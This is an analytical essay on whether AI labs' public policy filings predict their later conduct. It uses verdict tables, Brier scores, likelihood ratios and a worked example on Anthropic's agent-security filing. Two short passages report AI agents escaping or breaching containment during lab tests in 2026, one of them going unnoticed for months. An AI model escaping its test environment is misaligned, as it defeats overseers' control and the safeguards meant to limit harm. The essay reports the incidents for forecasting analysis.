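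The table includes statements from outside the consultations, because Altman's warning and the labs' decisions on the code did not come from filings.

| Claim | Date | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models should not count as high-risk by default (OpenAI) | September 2022 | Altman made the same objection publicly in May 2023 | Matched |
| Labelling AI content is enough, without a high-risk label (OpenAI) | September 2022 | It labelled images before it had to and signed the labelling code, but has not extended its marking to text | Partly matched |
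| OpenAI bans images of specific individuals | September 2022 | Its rules at the time restricted them, and it relaxed the rules in 2025 | Matched when written |
| OpenAI will leave the EU if it cannot comply with the AI Act | May 2023 | The final Act dropped the feature Altman objected to, and OpenAI stayed | Not testable |
| Meta will withhold its Llama model for images from the EU | July 2024 | The licences for Llama 3.2's image models and Llama 4 excluded the EU | Matched |
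| Meta will not sign the draft code as it stands | February 2025 | It also refused the revised version | Matched |
| The draft code is a step in the wrong direction (Google) | February 2025 | It signed the revised version but repeated some of its concerns | Partly matched |
| OpenAI will sign the code | July 2025 | It signed | Matched |
| Microsoft is likely to sign the code | July 2025 | It signed | Matched |
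| xAI will sign only the safety chapter | July 2025 | It had signed no other chapter by September 2026 | Matched |
| OpenAI and Anthropic intend to follow the code's safety chapter | August 2025 | The AI Office is asking about their incidents, but has announced no finding | Not testable yet |

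## How much should a filing change a forecast?

The six tables of verdicts above have 64 rows. Two only record that Anthropic took no position. Another two are predictions about events outside a lab's control (how courts would rule on fair use and how much power the largest training runs would need). The other 60 are claims about a lab's own practice, plans or views.

### Adding up the verdicts

| Claim type | Matched | Partly matched | Contradicted | Not testable | Testable claims that matched | 95% interval |
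|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 3 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 27% | 10–57% |
| Plan or commitment | 9 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 90% | 60–98% |
| Policy preference | 12 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 31–69% |
| Legal position | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 34–100% |
| Conditional warning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | — | — |
| All | 26 | 18 | 3 | 13 | 55% | 41–69% |

The descriptions include a few statements about how models work and whether licensing is feasible, as well as statements about a lab's own practice.

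The interval is the range of underlying match rates reasonably compatible with the count. Its ends, from a formula by the statistician Edwin Wilson, are (p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)) ÷ (1 + 3.84/n), where p is the observed share of matches and n is the number of claims. For example, 12 matches in 20 claims would give an interval of roughly 39% to 78%.

These intervals are too narrow because they only allow for chance. The cases were hand-picked because they were important or well documented, and the verdicts were made with the outcomes already known. Some claims also overlap. Of the nine plans that matched, four concern the same European code of practice, and Meta's doubts about licensing are counted twice.

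None of the 11 European claims came from a public filing. Without them, 19 of 38 testable claims matched, as did four of the five plans. Counting partial matches as matches makes an even bigger difference, raising the overall match rate from 55% to 94%.

Older claims did somewhat worse than newer ones.

| Year of the claim | Age in December 2026 | Matched | Partly matched | Contradicted | Not testable | Testable claims that matched |
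|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Almost 7 years | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| 2022–23 | 3 to 4 years | 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 37% |
| 2024 | Over 2 years | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 78% |
| 2025 | Over 1 year | 9 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 64% |

The rate is 42% for claims made before 2024 and 70% for later ones. This gap may not mean that filings become less reliable with age, because the two groups contain different kinds of claim. All 11 testable descriptions are from before 2024, and nine of the ten testable plans are from 2024 or later. Among policy preferences alone, 4 of 10 older claims and 8 of 14 newer ones matched, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers may still change their positions. OpenAI, for example, lists being "prepared to update our positions as we learn more" among the principles of its policy agenda.

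Some verdicts may still change, since the three-year period for many of the newer claims has not ended. Among the older claims, the "partly matched" verdict on the request for outside red teaming in Anthropic's 2023 accountability filing was a close call. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reports that on 10 June 2026, two days before the period for that filing ended, Anthropic called on Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models. "Partly matched" still seems right because Anthropic's 2025 proposal did not include outside testers. Changing the verdict to "matched" would raise the overall rate to 57%.

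### How a filing can be right 90% of the time and add nothing

Suppose 100 labs tell the government they will expand their data centres, and 90 of them do, so the filings are right 90% of the time. If a forecaster who looked only at the labs' past spending would also have given each lab a 90% chance of expanding, reading the filings would not have changed any of the forecasts.

Suppose 20 of 100 labs publish the weights of their next model. Of the 20 labs that had announced in a filing that they would, 12 did. The other eight that published were among the 80 labs that had made no announcement. The announcements were right only 60% of the time, but they were still useful. A forecaster without them would have had to give every lab a 20% chance of publishing, when the chance was 60% for labs that had announced and 10% for the rest.

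The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is their mean squared error, with an event counting as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, if the event happens and 0.7², or 0.49, if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

| | Data centres | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Announcements that came true | 90 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
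| Forecast without filings | 90% | 20% |
| Forecast with filings | 90% | 60% with an announcement, 10% without |
| Brier score without filings | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Brier score with filings | 0.09 | 0.12 |

In the data centre example, a forecaster who believed every filing and forecast 100% would score 0.10, slightly worse than one who ignored the filings.

Nobody can calculate such scores for the 60 real claims, because nobody wrote down a baseline before the outcomes were known. A probability chosen in hindsight would mostly measure how surprising the outcome feels today. For example, it is easy to say now that OpenAI's open models of 2025 were surprising and that its data centres were not. The tables also start from what labs said, so they leave out most cases in which a lab did something it had never mentioned, such as those of the eight labs in the example that published without an announcement.

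### Updating with a likelihood ratio

To use a likelihood ratio, a forecaster first converts the baseline into odds, which are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't. The forecaster then multiplies those odds by the ratio. A baseline of 30% means odds of 0.3 to 0.7, or about 0.43. A statement with a ratio of 2 doubles the odds to about 0.86, or a probability of about 46%. A ratio of 1 leaves the forecast at 30%.

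The ratios in the following table are guesses that illustrate the method. Nobody has measured them.

| Statement in the filing | Illustrative ratio | A 30% baseline becomes |
|---|---|---|
| A request that nearly every lab makes | 1 | 30% |
| A specific request that similar labs did not make | 2 | 46% |
| A plan with a name and a date | 5 | 68% |
| A specific denial that outsiders could check | 0.1 | 4% |

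How much a filing should change a forecast depends on what the baseline forecast already includes. If the filing describes a plan that the company has already announced elsewhere, as Stability AI had with Stable Diffusion 3, it should change the forecast very little.

Forecasters can also overcount repeated requests. If a lab makes the same request in three dockets and a forecaster multiplies the odds by 2 each time, the combined ratio is 8 and the forecast rises from 30% to 77%. That is correct only if each filing adds independent evidence. When the lab reuses a paragraph from one docket to the next, the combined ratio may be barely above 2. Repetition over several years, under different management or a different government, deserves more weight.

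### Reading a new filing

1. Pick out the statements that bear on the lab's own behaviour. For each one, write down the claim type, how firm the wording is, and any condition.
2. Look for the same statement in the lab's earlier filings and in those of its trade associations and competitors. New wording tells a forecaster more than old wording.
3. List the questions in the agency's notice that the lab did not answer.
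4. Ask what the lab would lose if the statement turned out to be false, and who would be in a position to notice.
5. Write down a forecast with a date, a probability, and a rule for deciding whether it came true. Keep the baseline next to it.

Even a statement with a number and a deadline needs careful reading. In October 2025, Lehane wrote that OpenAI was on "a clear path to securing the full $500 billion, 10 GW commitment" for Stargate by the end of that year. Being on a clear path to something is weaker than promising it. "Securing" might refer to an announced site, a signed contract or a finished building, and a forecaster has to choose one of these meanings before the deadline.

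*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public spreadsheet of governance proposals by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, with updates planned. Forecasters can use it to check quickly whether a company's position is unusual among its competitors.

Replies from other commenters are an easy way to check a filing's technical statements. In May 2026 the International Connectivity Coalition wrote to the Federal Communications Commission that Anthropic's comments on undersea cable security contained various technical errors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Gets Subsea Cable Security Wrong, Coalition Tells FCC* (2026). The coalition may have its own interests, but readers can at least use its letter to decide which statements to look up.

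Even if a filing shapes policy, it could be good evidence of what a government will do but weak evidence of what the lab will do. Dinesh's *Mapping the AI Ecosystem* compared seven companies' filings with the 2025 AI Action Plan to see what the government had adopted. The plan included both of Meta's specific ideas on permits, including a nationwide permit for data centres, but went against Google, OpenAI and Meta on export controls. Dinesh argues that the similarities can't be a coincidence because agencies must by law consider the comments they receive, but the plan came from a request for information, where that duty doesn't apply.

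### A worked example: Anthropic on AI agents

On 9 March 2026, Anthropic answered a request about AI agent security from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the former AI Safety Institute. Three statements in the filing bear on what Anthropic will do.

The first is a description. Anthropic wrote that CAISI had tested several Claude models before release under a voluntary agreement, and that this had "materially improved what we ship". The wording is firm and unconditional.

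Anthropic also wrote that it planned "to continue and expand" its research on how people use its agents, but it gave no deadline. The research it had recently published found, for instance, that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let the agent act without approving each step about twice as often as beginners did, but also interrupted it more often.

Finally, under the heading "Facilitation over prescription", Anthropic said it would prefer the government to put measurement, testing and information-sharing ahead of "prescriptive technical mandates", arguing that the technology was changing too fast for anyone to settle on a design.

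Anthropic's earlier filings suggest that this was not opposition to mandatory rules, though a coder in a hurry might record it that way. In 2023 it had asked for compulsory outside testing while warning against static standards, so it already treated requiring a test as different from requiring a design. In the 2026 filing it accepted that regulators might include "measurement expectations" in their rules where appropriate. Three months later it asked Congress for compulsory tests, and The American Bazaar (2026) reported that its proposals included government authority to block dangerous deployments. Anyone who had lowered their forecast because of the heading would have made it less accurate.

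The preference was also common. The Technology Policy Institute found that trade associations wanted voluntary, non-prescriptive guidance, and that Amazon and Microsoft were among the many commenters who preferred extending existing NIST frameworks to building new ones. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) lists information-sharing among the roles commenters suggested for government. A position that so many organisations share has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

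Anthropic did not answer Question 3, which asked how to assess the security of agents, although it discussed measurement under another question. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI all answered at least part of it. (The Technology Policy Institute's list of the questions each company addressed omits five that have their own headings in Anthropic's filing, so it is safer to check the original.)

In the filing, Anthropic advised organisations to run agents in sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit the damage an agent can do, and described the controls in its products. But it also wrote little about how it contained agents during its own tests, a subject that soon became important. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, summarises the company's account of a series of incidents that followed. The earliest took place in April 2026, a month after the filing,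 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began to review its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. None of this makes the filing false, but a reader could not have used it to estimate how fast Anthropic would notice such an incident.

Anthropic would face different consequences for each of the three statements if it were false. CAISI's staff know whether they tested Claude, and they work for the agency that received the filing, so a lie about the tests would have been reckless. Anthropic could drop the research with almost no consequences. Stating a policy preference carries no penalty, and Anthropic had a motive to state this one. The Technology Policy Institute expects even a voluntary NIST standard to be used to judge companies in negligence suits, government purchasing and insurance, which gives every company a reason to ask for flexible standards.

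These forecasts date from 5 December 2026. The baselines are judgements based on everything except the filing, and the ratios are again illustrative.

| Question | Baseline | Ratio | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Anthropic publish new figures on how often Claude Code users approve actions automatically or interrupt the agent, between now and 31 December 2027? | 50% | 1.5 | 60% |
| Will Anthropic report that CAISI tested a new Claude model before its release, for a model released between 1 January and 30 June 2027? | 75% | 1.1 | 77% |
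| Will Anthropic publicly support, by name, a federal bill that requires independent tests of the most powerful models, during 2027? | 60% | 1 | 60% |

The filing matters most for the first question. Many companies publish one study of their users and never repeat it, but Anthropic announced more studies and argued that policy should rest on data collected over time. The filing matters less for the second question because the cooperation with CAISI was already public. The main risks there are that Anthropic, which has delayed its next large training run, releases no new model in those six months, or that the government changes the arrangement. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it, so outsiders can't tell what it will mean for CAISI.

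The baseline for the third question rests on Anthropic's statements since June, but the political situation keeps it lower. When the White House presented an executive order and an accord with the industry in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Anthropic may also prefer to negotiate over a bill for a long time before endorsing it.

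If all three events happen, the forecasts will have a Brier score of 0.12, compared with 0.16 for the baselines. If none happens, the forecasts will score 0.44 and the baselines 0.39. Three questions are far too few to show whether the filing helped, but a forecaster who made this comparison for every filing would eventually learn whether filings improve forecasts.

### Other signals

A lab's registered position on a bill is usually better evidence of how the lab will treat that bill than a filing is, because the position concerns an actual text. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists Anthropic as a supporter and several trade associations as opposed unless legislators amended the bill. According to the analysis, some groups may not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments. A list of supporters also omits their reservations. The Future of Life Institute's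 *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) notes that when Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said it would prefer a federal law. Registered positions come late, and a filing may be the only evidence available a year or two before there is a bill.

American law requires regular lobbying reports, which list how much a company spent and which bills it discussed, but not which side it took. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the *Financial Times*. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter. A rise like OpenAI's or Anthropic's suggests that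 a lab will take a position on more bills, but doesn't show what the position will be.

The totals also combine AI with other issues. Dinesh added up the bills on which eight companies reported lobbying in 2024 and got 401, of which 84 had AI, algorithms or deepfakes in the title. By this measure, only 7 of the 108 bills Amazon lobbied on were about AI, compared with all 9 of OpenAI's. The 401 is a sum of the companies' separate lists, so a bill that four of them lobbied on counts four times. A search of titles would miss a bill on power lines, even if it mattered a great deal to data centres.

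Campaign donations are better evidence of what a donor wants when the recipient is known. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in donations from AI developers, executives and investors to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. That total includes donations from Anthropic and from Greg Brockman of OpenAI to groups with opposing aims, so it is useless for predicting what either donor wants. Capital spending is the best evidence on construction, because a company that has paid for turbines will probably use them.

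A lab's safety framework is usually more specific about technical behaviour than anything the lab tells an agency, and may include which test results trigger which safeguards. But how informative a framework is depends on what the lab reports about applying it. After OpenAI's agent escaped from a test in 2026, the Office of Rep. Casar complained that the company had not disclosed how it had classified the models involved under its Preparedness Framework, or whether the required safeguards were in place before the test began. Labs can also rewrite their frameworks, as OpenAI did when it removed the Medium level.

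Securities filings carry the heaviest penalties. In the United States, a company selling shares to the public for the first time is liable for material falsehoods in its registration documents even if nobody meant to mislead, and the usual legal protection for forecasts does not cover those documents. The American Bazaar reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had submitted documents for such a sale. If a prospectus and a public comment described the same safety practice differently, the difference would be more useful to a forecaster than either text alone. But lawyers write risk disclosures to cover almost anything that could go wrong, and Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies still often fail to mention the type of risk that later causes an incident.

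Filings are therefore most useful before a lab has spent money, registered a position or published a policy on a subject. Once it has done any of these, the forecaster should rely mostly on that evidence and use the filing to fill in details.

### The missing study

Measuring the likelihood ratios would take a study in two parts, one on old filings and one on new ones.

The first part would cover every filing that a fixed list of labs sent to a fixed list of dockets. This is manageable, since Dinesh gathered 36 comments from leading AI companies for a student paper, and ten claims from each would give 360. For each docket, the researchers would also list actions a lab might have taken on the subject, whether or not any lab mentioned them. Without this list, the data would omit labs that acted without saying so and labs that neither mentioned an action nor took it, and both are needed to calculate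 a ratio.

The coders should not know the outcomes. Fan and Yao coded samples of their environmental comments independently and without seeing the software's answers, then settled their disagreements. The software's labels agreed well with theirs on whether a comment addressed a particular requirement (a kappa of 0.82) and a little less well on whether the comment supported or opposed that requirement (about 0.70). Tran and colleagues had four people mark citations in six comments. They agreed perfectly on each citation's type, but less well on where it began and ended (0.71). Coders will therefore likely need more training to decide where a claim starts and stops than to decide its type.

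Hiding the outcomes is harder with AI labs than with environmental rules. Most people who can follow a filing on open weights also know what Meta did later. The researchers could remove names and dates, and recruit lawyers or economists who haven't followed the industry. A language model is no substitute, because it may have learned the outcomes from its training data. It would also be awkward to let Claude judge Anthropic or Gemini judge Google, a problem that did not arise when Tran and colleagues used both models to process citations.

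Forecasters should compare filings within the same docket where possible. Fan and Yao found that the Environmental Protection Agency revised 69% of the requirements that drew at least five comments and 52% of the others. When they compared requirements within the same rule, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Filings about data centres may likewise look more reliable than filings about licensing only because companies always build data centres. Comparing two labs that answered the same questions differently avoids this problem.

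Even a careful study of old filings would leave wide margins of error. Suppose it found 40 comparable cases in which a lab could have acted, and the lab did so in 20 of them. If labs had announced the action in 12 of those 20 cases and in 4 of the other 20, the likelihood ratio would be 0.6 divided by 0.2, or 3, with a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 7.7. A 30% baseline could then rise to anything between 33% and 77%.

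The second part would use filings that labs have yet to write, so that nobody can know the outcomes. As soon as an agency announces a request for comment, the researchers would write questions about what each lab will do over the next one to three years. They would randomly split forecasters into two groups. One group would receive information on each lab's past conduct, spending and public statements, and the other would receive the same information plus the lab's filing. Both would submit their probabilities before any question resolved, and the difference between their Brier scores would measure the filing's value. Language models could forecast as an extra group but not as the baseline. Spangher and colleagues found that models asked to write public comments mostly produce the claims that governments and businesses make, so a model's baseline might already contain the industry's view.

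The main obstacle to the study is getting enough questions. In the open-weights example, announcements had a ratio of 6 and cut the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.12. Detecting an improvement of that size with 80% reliability would take about 180 independent questions, and questions about the same lab or docket are not fully independent. Detecting a weaker signal would take many more. With six labs and ten questions per docket, each new docket would supply up to 60 questions, so the study would need several dockets and take a few years.
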